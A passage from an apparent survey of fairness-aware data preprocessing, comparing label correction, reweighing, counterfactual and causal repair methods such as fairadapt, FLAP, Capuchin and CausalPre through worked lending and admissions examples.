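In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) compare Luong, Ruggieri and Turini's method with their own, which changes as few labels as possible. They think Luong, Ruggieri and Turini's method probably produces legally better data, because fewer inconsistent decisions remain, but they are unsure whether a model trained on such data would be free of discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri found more cases of discrimination with a counterfactual version of the method, which accounts for the protected attribute's effect on income.

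### Replacing neighbours with buckets

A nearest neighbour may still be quite different from the applicant, since every applicant has k nearest neighbours however far away they are. Pappadà and Pauli (2022), in *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms*, therefore compare people who fall into the same buckets. Their score for a member of the protected group is

Dᵢ = yᵢ − (approval rate of the unprotected people in the same cell),

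where yᵢ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. A negative score is meant to indicate discrimination against the person.

Ordinary coarsened exact matching would leave some people without a score because nobody from the other group shares their cell. Pappadà and Pauli solve this by adding the covariates one at a time:

1. Start with no covariates, and compare the person with the whole unprotected group.
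2. Put the covariates in a random order and add the first one, so that the comparison covers only unprotected people in the same bucket.
3. Keep adding covariates. If the cell no longer contains any unprotected people, keep the last score.
4. Repeat with other random orders and average the results.

Suppose the covariates are income, debt and occupation, and the lender has refused Reed. In one order, the program adds income, then debt, then occupation. White applicants with her income and debt had an approval rate of 70 percent, but none of them shares her occupation, so her score stays at −0.70. In another order, the program adds occupation first. White applicants in her occupation had an approval rate of 80 percent, but none of them shares her income, so this order gives −0.80. The average of the two scores is −0.75.

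This score is harder to interpret than Δ because it leaves out how the lender treated other Black applicants. If officers approved 80 percent of both groups in a cell, every refused Black applicant there would score −0.8 even without discrimination. Approved Black applicants would score +0.2, so the average for Black applicants in the cell would be zero. The average can therefore help detect discrimination in a cell, but a single negative score is little evidence that the lender discriminated against that applicant.

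Pappadà and Pauli tested the method on three datasets, with non-white people as the protected group in each:

| Dataset | People | Favourable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 |
| Parolees in New York State | 40,704 | Lowest level of supervision |
| Inmates in New York City | 7,458 | Minimum-security custody |

They first made versions of the data without discrimination, for instance by shuffling the race column. The bucket scores for these versions differed from those for the original data, but a neighbour score with k = 32 hardly changed. They also added discrimination by making some protected people's outcomes unfavourable and some other people's outcomes favourable. The bucket scores fell when they changed 5 percent of outcomes in each group and fell further at 10 percent.

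To test prevention, the researchers changed the outcomes of the people with the most suspicious scores and trained a classification tree on the result. On the Adult data, the tree usually made more correct predictions and found more of the true positives when the outcomes were corrected with buckets rather than neighbours, though not at some of the lower thresholds. Across all three datasets, they conclude only that buckets do better in some cases.

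The bucket scores' greater sensitivity has a drawback. When Pappadà and Pauli added an artificial column that was correlated with race but irrelevant to the outcome, the bucket scores changed more than the neighbour scores. A lender would not want an irrelevant column to affect which refusals it reverses. The inmate data also contain only about 870 white people, whose treatment sets the norm for everyone else.

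### Correcting group rates without pairs

Kamiran and Calders use two main ways of changing the data until both groups have the same rate of favourable labels. They don't look for individual victims.

Relabelling, which they call massaging, turns some refusals in the protected group into approvals and an equal number of approvals in the other group into refusals. The number of changes in each group is

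M = d × n₁ × n₀ / n,

where d is the difference between the groups' approval rates, n₁ and n₀ are the groups' sizes, and n is the total. In their example, an employer hired 4 of 5 men and 2 of 5 women, so M = 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. A preliminary model scores everyone's chance of being hired. The rejected woman with the highest score, 40 percent, becomes a hire, and the hired man with the lowest score, 69 percent, becomes a rejection. The aim of choosing borderline people is to lose as little accuracy as possible.

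Reweighing leaves the labels alone and gives each record the weight

w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y).

There are fewer hired women than there would be if sex and hiring were independent, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Each hired man gets 0.75, each rejected woman 0.67 and the one rejected man 2. This is a form of joint balancing, resampling or reweighting the data so that the label and the protected attribute are statistically independent.

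Both methods ignore whether the groups differ in other ways. The table shows the approval rates in the lending example after each correction.

| Training data | White, high income | White, low income | Black, high income | Black, low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 15 unjust refusals changed | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Relabelling by group | 0.90 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
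| Reweighing by group | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

Relabelling by group changes 21 labels in each group. All 21 white applicants who lose their approval have low incomes, because the preliminary model ranks low-income applicants lowest. Reweighing leaves Black applicants with higher approval rates than white applicants with the same income. Whether this is a fault depends on why the groups' incomes differ. Pappadà and Pauli observe that equal rates for unequal groups may seem unjust to individuals, but accepting the inequality may perpetuate the discrimination that caused it.

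Kamiran and Calders reduced the gaps considerably in their experiments. In their version of the Adult data, with 48,842 people, men were 19.45 percentage points more likely than women to have a high income. A decision tree trained on the original data predicted high incomes for men 16.48 points more often than for women, and deleting the sex column left the gap at 16.65. A variant of reweighing that duplicates or removes borderline records cut the gap to 3.32 points and lowered accuracy from 86.05 to 84.3 percent. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, the same variant reduced the gap from 17.93 points to 0.11. Relabelling also offered one of the best compromises between accuracy and equal rates, and ordinary reweighing did somewhat worse.

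### Whose decisions are the standard?

Methods that compare similar people assume the unprotected group was treated correctly. If white applicants were approved 90 percent of the time, the corrected data will show the same approval rate for similar Black applicants. But the loan officers may have been too generous to white applicants instead of too strict with Black ones. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of an employer who prefers men and therefore hires too many men and rejects too many women. *FAIRLABEL* (2023) has separate procedures for changing refusals to approvals for the minority and approvals to refusals for the majority, and calls the task "inherently ill-posed" because nobody knows the true labels. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) objects that, without such knowledge, correction must rely on assumptions about each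 group that may be wrong.

Defenders can reply that discrimination law uses the same standard. The Australian Sex Discrimination Act, which Kamiran and Calders quote, defines discrimination as treating someone less favourably than a person of the opposite sex in similar circumstances. On that definition, a woman refused a loan has a complaint if the lender approved similar men, even if it was too generous to them. Leaving the labels alone isn't neutral either, because the model trained on matched pairs used the average of the officers' two standards, which is no better justified than the standard they applied to white applicants.

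This reply is convincing if the lender wants to treat similar applicants alike, but weaker if it wants to know who will repay, because it could treat applicants alike and still make bad loans. Repayment records would help, but the lender has none for the applicants it refused.

The pattern of decisions can occasionally show which group's labels are wrong. Favier and colleagues give an invented example in which an employer accepted none of the men with a bachelor's degree, three quarters of those with a master's and all of those with a doctorate. The rates for women were zero, one half and two thirds. Suppose that men and women with the same degree deserved the same rate, and that any bias changed labels at random, regardless of degree. Random changes to the men's labels would have pulled their rates away from 0 and 100 percent, so the men's labels must be correct, and the employer must have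 rejected a third of the women who deserved acceptance. Real approval rates are seldom this extreme, and when they aren't, several explanations fit the same records.

Another approach, *iFlipper* (Zhang, Tae and colleagues, 2022), treats neither group as the standard. It changes the fewest labels needed to bring disagreements between similar people below a chosen limit. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every large case quickly), so *iFlipper* uses an approximation. In the paper's tests, it gave better accuracy and more consistent treatment of similar people than the other pre-processing methods. But changing the fewest labels favours whichever decision is more common among similar people, so where unjust refusals outnumber approvals, the smallest correction is to refuse the approved applicants too.

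### What later tests found

Later work ties the choice between relabelling and reweighing to the source of the bias. Favier and colleagues show that reweighing multiplies each group's odds of approval by a constant. That reverses a selection bias in which, for example, the records of approved Black applicants were more likely to go missing, but it does not reverse label bias. If officers refuse a fixed share of the Black applicants who deserve approval, the probability of approval shrinks by that share, and no constant multiple of the odds restores it for everyone. In the researchers' experiments on artificial data, reweighing failed against label bias, as they had predicted. It also did poorly against selection bias, which they could not fully explain.

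*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) reaches a more favourable result for reweighting. It proves that, under certain conditions, reweighting recovers the best possible classifier from data with label bias, while requiring demographic parity does not. This is a weaker goal than recovering every applicant's true probability, since a classifier only has to put each applicant on the correct side of the line between approval and refusal. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) also corrects for biased labels with weights, without changing the labels. A lender that accepts that its labels are biased therefore doesn't necessarily have to rewrite its records.

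Researchers have also questioned how the early experiments measured success. Kamiran and Calders counted a prediction as correct if it agreed with the original label, so a model lost accuracy whenever it disagreed with an unjust decision. To address this, Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, introduced a dataset with two labels for each person, the one the person deserved and one from decision-makers who were biased against men. Researchers can train a method on the biased labels and test it on the fair ones. According to Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, some methods in Lenders and Calders's early experiments looked good on the biased labels but did worse on the fair ones.

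Legast and colleagues took real datasets with little discrimination, added known amounts of label or selection bias, and tested the trained models on the unbiased versions. Fairness and accuracy no longer conflicted, but the best methods depended on the kind of bias. How well newer correction methods work also depends on how many labels are wrong. *GFLC* (2025), which corrects labels while trying to treat groups equally, reports its clearest improvements when the share of wrong labels is high.

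## The case for computing counterfactuals from a causal model

If race affects income, a Black applicant might have earned more and owed less had she been white, so a white applicant with similar finances does not show what would have happened to her. Researchers who make this objection to matching use a structural causal model to calculate what her income and debts would have been.

Kusner and colleagues explain the objection using background factors, perhaps talent or luck. These factors affect a person's circumstances, but the file does not record them and race does not affect them. Suppose being Black lowers a person's income, and a Black applicant and a white applicant have the same income. The Black applicant must then have had more favourable background factors. Matching the two on income therefore pairs people whose background factors differ, whereas a counterfactual should hold those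 factors fixed and let income change.

### What Reed would have earned

The calculation has three steps, known as abduction, action and prediction. Take Reed, the Black applicant from the earlier example, who earns $60,000 and has a debt-to-income ratio of 35 percent. An invented model of her finances has two equations:

Income = 90 − 25 × A + U₁

Debt-to-income ratio = 50 − 0.2 × Income + U₂

Income is in thousands of dollars, the debt ratio is in percent, and A is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white applicants. U₁ and U₂ are the background factors, which average zero in both groups. In this model, being Black lowers income by $25,000, and race affects the debt ratio only through income.

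1. Infer the background factors. Reed's U₁ is 60 − (90 − 25) = −5, and her U₂ is 35 − (50 − 12) = −3.
2. Change the attribute. Set A to 0 and leave U₁ and U₂ as they are.
3. Recompute everything that follows from the change. Her income becomes 90 − 5 = 85, and her debt ratio becomes 50 − 17 − 3 = 30.

According to the model, Reed would have earned $85,000 and had a debt ratio of 30 percent if she had been white. Exact matching on both covariates would instead pair her with a white applicant who earns $60,000 and has a ratio of 35 percent. His U₁ is −30, so he earns $30,000 less than the average white applicant, while Reed earns only $5,000 less than the average Black applicant.

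Computing Reed's counterfactual also changes the choice of real partner. Nearest-neighbour matching paired her with Adams, who earns $52,000. Of the three candidates, the closest to her computed counterfactual is Baker, who earns $105,000.

### Training on the background factors

Kusner and colleagues prove that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. The lender can therefore train on the background factors U₁ and U₂ instead of income and the debt ratio. Reed then gets the same score as a white applicant who earns $85,000 and has a debt ratio of 30 percent, because their background factors are equal. The lender has to know each new applicant's race to calculate these factors, but would not need it to use a model trained on matched pairs.

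A counterfactually fair model of this kind can look unfair in a test that uses matched pairs. One such test measures the within-pair gap, the average absolute difference between a model's predictions for the two members of a pair. Reed and a white applicant with the same income and debts have U₁ values of −5 and −30, so a model that rewards a higher U₁ will score Reed above him. Such differences can make the gap large. A model that scores applicants only on income and debts has no gap within exact pairs, but it gives Reed a lower score than she would have received if she had been white.

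The choice also affects the groups' average scores. In the lending example, a gap of 5.7 percentage points remained after matching because white applicants had higher incomes. Training on background factors would close that gap. Kusner and colleagues show that such a model satisfies demographic parity whenever race and the covariates determine the background factors exactly, as they do in Reed's case.

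Their main experiment used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and scores on the law school admission test. The researchers believed that race and sex affected both predictors, so they could not use those grades or scores directly. One of their models assumed that a single hidden factor, "knowledge", influenced all the scores, and another gave each score its own additive background factor, as in Reed's equations. The table shows the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of a prediction error.

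| Inputs to the prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Grades, test scores, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Grades and test scores | 0.894 |
| Additive background factors | 0.918 |
| Hidden "knowledge" factor | 0.929 |

The additive model's error was about 5 percent larger than that of the model that used every input, but the researchers measured error against first-year grades, which they also considered biased.

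### Rewriting the training data

A lender can also keep ordinary covariates and replace each Black applicant's record with a computed one. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, do this by preserving people's ranks, and they provide software called fairadapt. In their example a bank wants to predict loan repayment, and sex affects both education and salary. The method rewrites a woman's record in this order:

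1. If she has more education than 60 percent of the women, replace her education with the level that exceeds that of 60 percent of the men.
2. Find how her salary ranks among women with her original education, and replace it with the salary of the same rank among men with her new education.
3. Adjust the label in the same way, using the new education and salary.

For education, the new value x̃ satisfies

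P(X ≥ x | A = 1) = P(X ≥ x̃ | A = 0),

where A = 1 stands for women. The lender may exempt a covariate if it considers the protected attribute's effect on it legitimate. Such covariates are called resolving variables. Physical strength might be one when an employer hires for heavy work, Plečko and Meinshausen suggest, but not when a college recruits students for athletics training.

In the earlier lending example, the result depends heavily on whether income is exempt. A yes-or-no label has no exact rank, so the method changes some refusals to approvals at random. In the high-income bucket, officers refused 20 percent of Black applicants and 10 percent of white applicants, so the method changes each Black applicant's refusal with probability one half. In the low-income bucket, they refused 30 and 20 percent, so the probability is one third. On average this changes 15 refusals, the same number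 that the race penalty caused, but the method does not identify which applicants the officers treated unfairly. If income is not exempt, the method also moves about 86 of the 100 low-income Black applicants to the high-income bucket.

| Applicants | Share in the high bucket | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 89% |
| Black, original data | 33% | 73% |
| Black, income exempt | 33% | 83% |
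| Black, income rewritten | 90% | 89% |

#### Warping

In *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023) try to reconstruct the data of a "fictitious, normatively desired" world in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome by any route. They rewrite every variable that the protected attribute affects, a process they call "warping".

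In the paper's credit example, sex affects the size of the loan a person asks for, and age is a confounder. The method predicts loan size from age, separately for women and men, and ranks each woman's prediction error among the women's errors. It then takes the men's error of the same rank and adds it to the prediction for a man of her age. It adjusts savings and the credit-risk label in similar steps. The lender trains on these adjusted, or "warped", records and must also warp each new female applicant's record before scoring her.

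In 1,000 simulations where the researchers knew the true causal graph, warping cut the average difference between men's and women's predicted credit risk from 0.112 to −0.002. Warping men's records towards women's worked nearly as well, leaving a difference of 0.007, but it changed the overall level of the predictions. The lender therefore has to decide which group's treatment to use as the standard, as it does when it corrects labels.

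#### FLAP and its two conditions

*On Learning and Testing of Counterfactual Fairness through Data Preprocessing* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) examines when rewriting the covariates guarantees counterfactual fairness. Its algorithm, FLAP (Fair Learning through dAta Preprocessing), has two procedures.

Orthogonalization takes a person's value for a covariate, subtracts their group's average, and adds the average of the whole population. If one applicant in eight is Black, the average income in Reed's model is $86,875. Reed earns $5,000 less than her group's average, so her processed income is $81,875. A white applicant who earns $85,000 gets the same figure, as he should, because he has the same U₁.

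This procedure guarantees counterfactual fairness if a change in the background factors changes the covariate by the same amount in both groups. Reed's income equation meets this condition. The guarantee would fail if the same talent added $10,000 to a Black applicant's income and $20,000 to a white applicant's, since equally talented applicants from the two groups would have different processed incomes.

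The other procedure, marginal distribution mapping, uses ranks. It finds the income at Reed's rank in each group and averages the two, weighted by group size. It needs only the weaker condition that background factors change the covariate in the same direction in both groups. For example, talent may raise white incomes more than Black incomes, as long as it raises both.

Test scores with a maximum can violate both conditions. Suppose boys receive more schooling than girls, and many boys reach the top score. Extra talent no longer raises those boys' scores, though it would still raise the score of an equally talented girl. In a simulation of this case, none of the algorithms Chen and colleagues compared was counterfactually fair, although a version of FLAP came closest.

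Unlike fairadapt and warping, FLAP does not change the labels, so a model trained on its output still learns from the officers' unfair refusals and averages the race penalty over everyone, as the model trained on matched pairs does. Such a model can satisfy counterfactual fairness and still give applicants of both races lower scores than they would have received without discrimination.

### Searching for neighbours around the counterfactual

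A computed record has no decision attached, because no loan officer ever saw it. Alvarez and Ruggieri therefore look for real people who resemble the computed record. They introduced this method, counterfactual situation testing, in 2023 and extended it in 2025. It differs from ordinary situation testing in one step. When a woman complains of discrimination, it looks for the k men most similar to her computed counterfactual, instead of the k men most similar to her.

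In the loan example, the woman has a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. The causal model gives her a male counterfactual with a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852, so the method searches for her match among considerably richer men.

The researchers counted a case as potential discrimination if the refusal rate was higher among the women than among the men, by any margin. They tested two sets of decisions, and for the second they also ran the test by race. With k = 15, the methods flagged the following numbers of people:

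| Decisions and protected group | Ordinary situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, women | 55 | 288 |
| Law school admissions, non-white applicants | 33 | 256 |
| Law school admissions, women | 77 | 78 |

The loan data explain the large difference in the first row. Among the cases that only the counterfactual method flagged, the bank had refused 92 percent of the women in the comparison groups. It had also refused 99 percent of the men with similar finances, so the ordinary method did not flag these cases. But the bank had refused only 5 percent of the men near the computed counterfactuals, whose salaries were about $11,000 higher.

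The law school results differ between race and sex because sex had very little effect on grades or test scores in the equations that Kusner and colleagues had already fitted to the same survey. A woman's computed counterfactual therefore has nearly the same scores as she does, so both methods search among much the same men.

These counts do not measure discrimination by real institutions. Alvarez and Ruggieri simulated the loan applicants with equations that lowered women's salaries and balances, and they wrote the bank's approval rule themselves. The law students' scores are real, but the researchers also wrote the admission rule. Neither rule used race or sex. The extra cases come from the protected attribute's effect on the inputs, and a bank might still justify its use of salary in court. Alvarez and Ruggieri therefore treat a flagged case as initial evidence that the decision-maker can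 rebut.

#### Why a counterfactually fair decision can be flagged

For an individual decision, counterfactual fairness requires only that a woman and her computed counterfactual receive the same answer. Counterfactual situation testing also compares a group of applicants similar to her with a group similar to her counterfactual. When Alvarez and Ruggieri included each woman and her counterfactual in their respective groups, the method flagged 420 of the 1,712 women in the loan data. In 376 of these cases, the bank had refused the woman but would have approved her counterfactual. The other 44 decisions were counterfactually fair.

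Most of those 44 women were probably close to the bank's cut-off. The bank approved anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeded $225,000. The women in these comparison groups averaged about $227,000 on that measure, while the men averaged about $260,000. A woman just above the cut-off and her counterfactual both get the loan, but some of the women most like her fall below it. The bank refused 35 percent of the women in these groups and none of the men.

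Whether such a case should count as individual discrimination is debatable, since the woman herself may have been approved. Alvarez and Ruggieri argue that a single comparison is too little evidence for a court, which wants to know whether the case is part of a wider pattern. Their method attaches a confidence interval to each comparison, and at k = 15, only 272 of the 420 cases were statistically significant.

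The result also depends on k. As k grows, the two groups eventually include everyone in the data, and the test becomes a comparison of the groups' overall refusal rates. With k = 250, the version that leaves out the woman and her counterfactual flagged 534 women instead of 288.

### The equations are assumptions too

Kusner and colleagues concede much of Ghoba and Colaner's objection that a causal model can add its own bias. Infinitely many sets of structural equations can fit the same data, and even experiments on every variable could not settle which is right.

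Suppose U₁ in Reed's model is distributed symmetrically around zero. The loan records would then have the same distribution if white applicants' income were 90 − U₁ instead of 90 + U₁, but Reed's counterfactual income would be $95,000 instead of $85,000. The alternative equation is implausible, because it turns whatever held Reed back into an advantage for a white person, but nobody could rule it out using loan records.

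Assuming that ranks are preserved rules out such reversals. Plečko and Meinshausen defend this assumption by arguing that it changes the data as little as possible and keeps people in their original order. They also think it would be hard to justify taking away a very successful person's high rank in the counterfactual world. These are reasons to consider the assumption fair, but they aren't evidence that it is true.

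#### Who gets into the file

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) raise another objection from within causal research in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*. They point out that the usual models assume that background factors are independent and that the protected attribute shares no causes with the other variables. Together these assumptions imply that the Black applicants, had they been white, would on average have been just like the actual white applicants. Researchers can normally expect this only in a randomised trial, where chance decides who receives the treatment.

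Selection into the data can make the assumption false. In the 1950s, many men who applied to law school would not have attended college if they had been born female, so they would have had no grades to compare. Fawkes and colleagues also imagine an applicant whose disability halves the hours she can study. If she still reaches the application stage, she is probably exceptional, and without the disability she would have outperformed most other applicants. The usual model would predict that without the disability she would have been an average applicant.

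The same could happen to Reed. Suppose discrimination discourages all but the most successful Black people from applying for loans. Reed may then earn well above the average for Black people, even though she earns $5,000 less than the average Black applicant. In that case, she might have earned much more than $85,000 had she been white. Fawkes and colleagues prove that the usual kind of model can give the correct counterfactuals only if the randomised-trial condition still holds among the people who were selected.

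#### How wrong can the model be?

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measure how much an omitted common cause could matter. In the law school data, for instance, a family's wealth might improve both a student's grades and test scores. A model that assumes independent background factors would miss this, and its estimates of those factors might no longer be independent of race. The test has four steps:

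1. Fit the model without confounding and train a counterfactually fair predictor on its background factors.
2. Fit a second model in which the background factors are correlated, and use it to compute each person's counterfactual.
3. Measure how far the predictor's scores change between the real people and these counterfactuals.
4. Search for the correlations, up to a chosen maximum, that make the change largest.

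No one can determine the correct correlation from the data, so an expert has to judge whether a correlation large enough to cause serious unfairness is plausible. Kilbertus and colleagues report that even under strong confounding, the fairness of these predictors deteriorated less than that of standard predictors, whether or not the standard ones used the protected attribute. This supports using an imperfect causal model over none, but the test varies only the correlations, so it does not cover an effect of race that the model omits or the selection problem that Fawkes and colleagues describe.

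Bothmann and colleagues tested a different mistake by simulating data in which age was related to sex, then warping the data as if the two were unrelated. The difference between men's and women's predictions fell from 0.172 to 0.036, about a fifth of its original size. With the correct graph, warping had removed almost all of the difference.

#### What survives a wrong model

Defenders of computed counterfactuals can cite Plečko and Meinshausen's proof that, if no covariate is exempt, a model trained on data adapted by their method satisfies demographic parity even if preserving ranks gives the wrong counterfactuals. This protects groups, but the counterfactuals were computed to treat each person fairly. Kusner and colleagues themselves warn that a guarantee about averages could hold while a model discriminated strongly against half of the people and in favour of the other half.

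Alvarez and Ruggieri give a more practical answer: the people involved in a dispute should agree on the causal model, and whether it is the true one is secondary. For example, a bank and a regulator might agree on how much sex affects salaries before they test the bank's decisions. Such an agreement makes the assumptions public and gives both sides something definite to criticise. But Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that other models could describe the same data, and a different agreement could produce a different list of victims.

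Matching on income does not avoid the problem either. If the race effect in Reed's first equation were zero instead of $25,000, her counterfactual would have her actual income and debts, and an exactly matched white applicant would share her background factors. A lender that calls this applicant her counterfactual is therefore assuming that race has no effect on her finances. If the lender claims only that it is comparing borrowers fairly, it needs to justify leaving out the effect of race on income.

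## Which characteristics should a pair share?

A lender that pairs Black and white applicants on income alone will usually find a larger gap in approvals than one that also pairs them on debt and neighbourhood. Each added characteristic makes the partners more alike, but if race influenced that characteristic, matching on it also removes part of the effect of race from the comparison. Researchers disagree about which characteristics a pair should share, and some doubt that race can be separated from them.

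### How the list changes the measured gap

In an invented loan file, white applicants with low incomes, high debts and an address in South had a 50 percent chance of approval. A high income added 20 percentage points, low debts added 10, and an address in North added 10. Black applicants had a chance 4 points lower than white applicants with the same income, debts and neighbourhood. The two groups also lived in different circumstances:

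| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 80% | 40% |
| Low debts, among high earners | 75% | 55% |
| Low debts, among low earners | 50% | 30% |
| Address in North, at any income and debt | 80% | 30% |

The lender pairs every Black applicant with a white applicant, and repeats the exercise with a longer list each time.

| Partners share | White partners approved | Black applicants approved | Gap |
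|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all white applicants) | 81% | 61% | 20 points |
| Income | 72% | 61% | 11 points |
| Income and debts | 70% | 61% | 9 points |
| Income, debts and neighbourhood | 65% | 61% | 4 points |

The officers' decisions are the same in every row. If income, debts and neighbourhood are all mediators, the 16 points that disappeared are as much an effect of race as the 4 that remain. A regulator asking how much race disadvantaged the Black applicants could correctly report 20 points, while a lender asking whether its officers treated similar borrowers differently could correctly report 4.

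A list that is too short causes the opposite error. Suppose officers approved applicants over 40 ten points more often than younger ones, and that among applicants with the same income, debts and neighbourhood, 60 percent of the white applicants and 30 percent of the Black applicants were over 40. Age accounts for 3 of the remaining 4 points. Because age is a confounder, those 3 points are not an effect of race. A lender that leaves age off the list will therefore overstate its officers' discrimination. If the Black applicants had been older by the same margin, leaving out age would have hidden 3 points of discrimination.

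In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44.3 percent of the men who applied to its graduate school and 34.6 percent of the women (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, *Capuchin*, 2019). Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Within departments, the figures slightly favoured women, so matching men and women by department would have removed the gap.

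Matching on department can also create a gap where nobody discriminated. In an example from Salimi and colleagues, a college admits all qualified applicants and nobody else, and half of each sex is qualified. Out of 100 women, 50 apply to department A, of whom 40 are qualified, and 50 apply to department B, of whom 10 are qualified. Out of 100 men, 10 apply to A, of whom all are qualified, and 90 apply to B, of whom 40 are qualified. Department A therefore admits 80 percent of its female applicants and 100 percent of its male applicants, and department B admits 20 percent and 44 percent. Women do worse in both departments although the college ignores sex. The choice of department depends on both sex and qualifications, so a man and a woman in the same department tend to differ in qualifications. A lender could make the same mistake by matching on the type of loan, if applicants choose it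 partly because of prospects that the file doesn't record.

### What the list does to the trained model

The choice of shared characteristics affects a lender's model even if the lender only wants a training set, not an estimate of the effect of race. Suppose it pairs applicants on income and debts, then trains a model on income, debts and neighbourhood. Among the paired applicants, 27 percent of those in North and 78 percent of those in South are Black. The model learns to score northern applicants 12 points higher. Ten of those points come from the officers' preference for North, and the other 2 come from using neighbourhood as a proxy for race.

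Adding neighbourhood to the match removes the 2 points and leaves the 10. A matched column no longer works as a proxy, but the model can still use it. Because so many more white applicants live in North, the officers' preference alone is worth 5 points to the average white applicant. A lender that considers this unfair has to remove neighbourhood from the model's inputs. If it pairs people on income and debts and gives the model only those two columns, the model learns the officers' 20 points for a high income and 10 points for low debts, with nothing added for race or neighbourhood.

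For each column, the lender must decide whether partners need to have the same value and whether the model may use the column. Both decisions depend on whether the column is a legitimate reason to treat people differently.

### Declaring which attributes may count

Salimi and colleagues require the user to state that judgement before working with the data. The user lists the admissible attributes, through which the protected attribute may legitimately influence the decision. Everything else is inadmissible. A lender might list income and debts as admissible but leave out neighbourhood.

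Their criterion, justifiable fairness, requires that

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = 0), do(K = k)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = 1), do(K = k))

for every set of attributes K that includes all the admissible ones. The "do" stands for an intervention, which sets a variable to a value instead of merely observing it. In words, if someone could fix an applicant's income and debts, and any other columns they liked, changing race would not change the distribution of decisions. A model meets the criterion if every causal path from race to its decision runs through an admissible attribute.

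Testing this directly would take a causal graph. Salimi and colleagues prove that the lender can do without one if its training data satisfy

Y ⊥ (A, I) | L,

where L is the set of admissible attributes and I the set of inadmissible ones. Among applicants with the same income and debts, neither race nor neighbourhood may help to predict the label. Any model whose predictions stay close to the approval rates in such data is justifiably fair.

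Matching equalises the groups' finances, but the labels still reflect the officers' harsher treatment. Capuchin, the system that Salimi and colleagues built, changes the data until applicants with the same finances have the same approval rate, but it can leave the difference between the groups' finances unchanged.

#### How Capuchin repairs the data

The repair consists of adding and removing records. Suppose that, among high earners with low debts, officers approved 8 of 10 white applicants and 4 of 8 Black applicants. Several repairs would equalise the rates:

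- Removing three of the refused Black applicants brings the Black rate up to 80 percent.
- Adding six refused white applicants brings the white rate down to 50 percent.
- Resampling both groups at their combined rate gives each 67 percent.

All three satisfy the independence condition. Salimi and colleagues define the best repair as the one that changes the fewest records, which here means removing the three refusals. But if the group had contained 5 white applicants, 4 of them approved, and 16 Black applicants, 8 of them approved, the smallest repair would have changed three white records and left both races with an approval rate of 50 percent. The number of applicants of each race, rather than any view about which decisions were right, would determine the standard the model learns.

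Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. One version of Capuchin uses a MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies as many of the given logical conditions as it can, and others approximate the answer with matrix algebra.

The independence condition is also stricter than the fairness criterion. If the user marks only department as admissible, the college that selects only on qualifications fails the condition, because men and women in the same department have different admission rates. Capuchin would then alter the records of a college that Salimi and colleagues classify as fair.

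In one test on the Adult census data, sex was the protected attribute. It was allowed to affect income through education, occupation and working hours (the admissible attributes), but not through marital status. The income column gives household income for married people, and the data contain more married men than married women, so marital status gives men a misleading advantage. A partial repair removed almost half of the measured discrimination and lowered accuracy by only 1 percent. However, the discrimination measure compares men and women with the same admissible attributes, so it does not count any disadvantage that reached women through education or occupation.

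Salimi and colleagues also examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, using records from Broward County, Florida. They compared Black and white defendants with similar criminal histories by taking the ratio of the groups' odds, where 1 means no difference. The ratio was between 0.7 and 0.9 for recorded reoffending but between 0.3 and 0.5 for the tool's scores, so the scores exaggerated the racial difference by a factor of about two. When they tried two older methods that aim for equal rates across whole groups, the overall rates moved closer together, but the gap among people with similar records sometimes grew.

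#### CausalPre and larger files

Adding and removing records can damage other patterns in the data. *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) gives the example of an employer that hires men for manual labour more readily than women, regardless of strength. A repair designed only to achieve independence may produce a file in which every man is strong and every woman is weak. The hiring rule then looks fair, but the file no longer describes real applicants.

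Their method keeps the relationships among the covariates and replaces the labels. It aims for the distribution

P′(X, A, Y) = P(X, A) × P(Y | L),

where X contains all the covariates and L only those that may influence the decision. In the lending example, Black applicants would still have lower incomes on average, but the program would draw each new label from the approval rate for that income and level of debt, whatever the applicant's race or address.

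Estimating P(X, A) directly is impossible for a file with many columns, since 20 columns with ten possible values each have 10²⁰ combinations. CausalPre therefore groups closely related columns into small overlapping sets. It generates the values for one set at a time and uses the shared columns to link each set to the next.

On a US census file with about 196,000 records and 28 columns, Zheng and colleagues reduced measured discrimination by 77 percent for logistic regression, 69 percent for a random forest and 59 percent for a neural network. Predictive performance fell by less than 0.7 percent, and the processing took under two minutes. They also ran the program on artificial files with 60 million records and up to 70 columns. The only version of Capuchin that could handle such files ran out of memory at 20 columns. In their tests, Capuchin often removed so much information that a lender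 would have done better to delete the sensitive and inadmissible columns.

If the user forgets to specify whether a column is allowed, Capuchin rules it out and CausalPre allows it. A lender using CausalPre that overlooks a proxy, perhaps the applicant's bank branch, would therefore leave it in use. A regulator also cannot pull the loan file behind a CausalPre record, as they could with a matched pair, because CausalPre generates its records.

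### Pairing people who received the same decision

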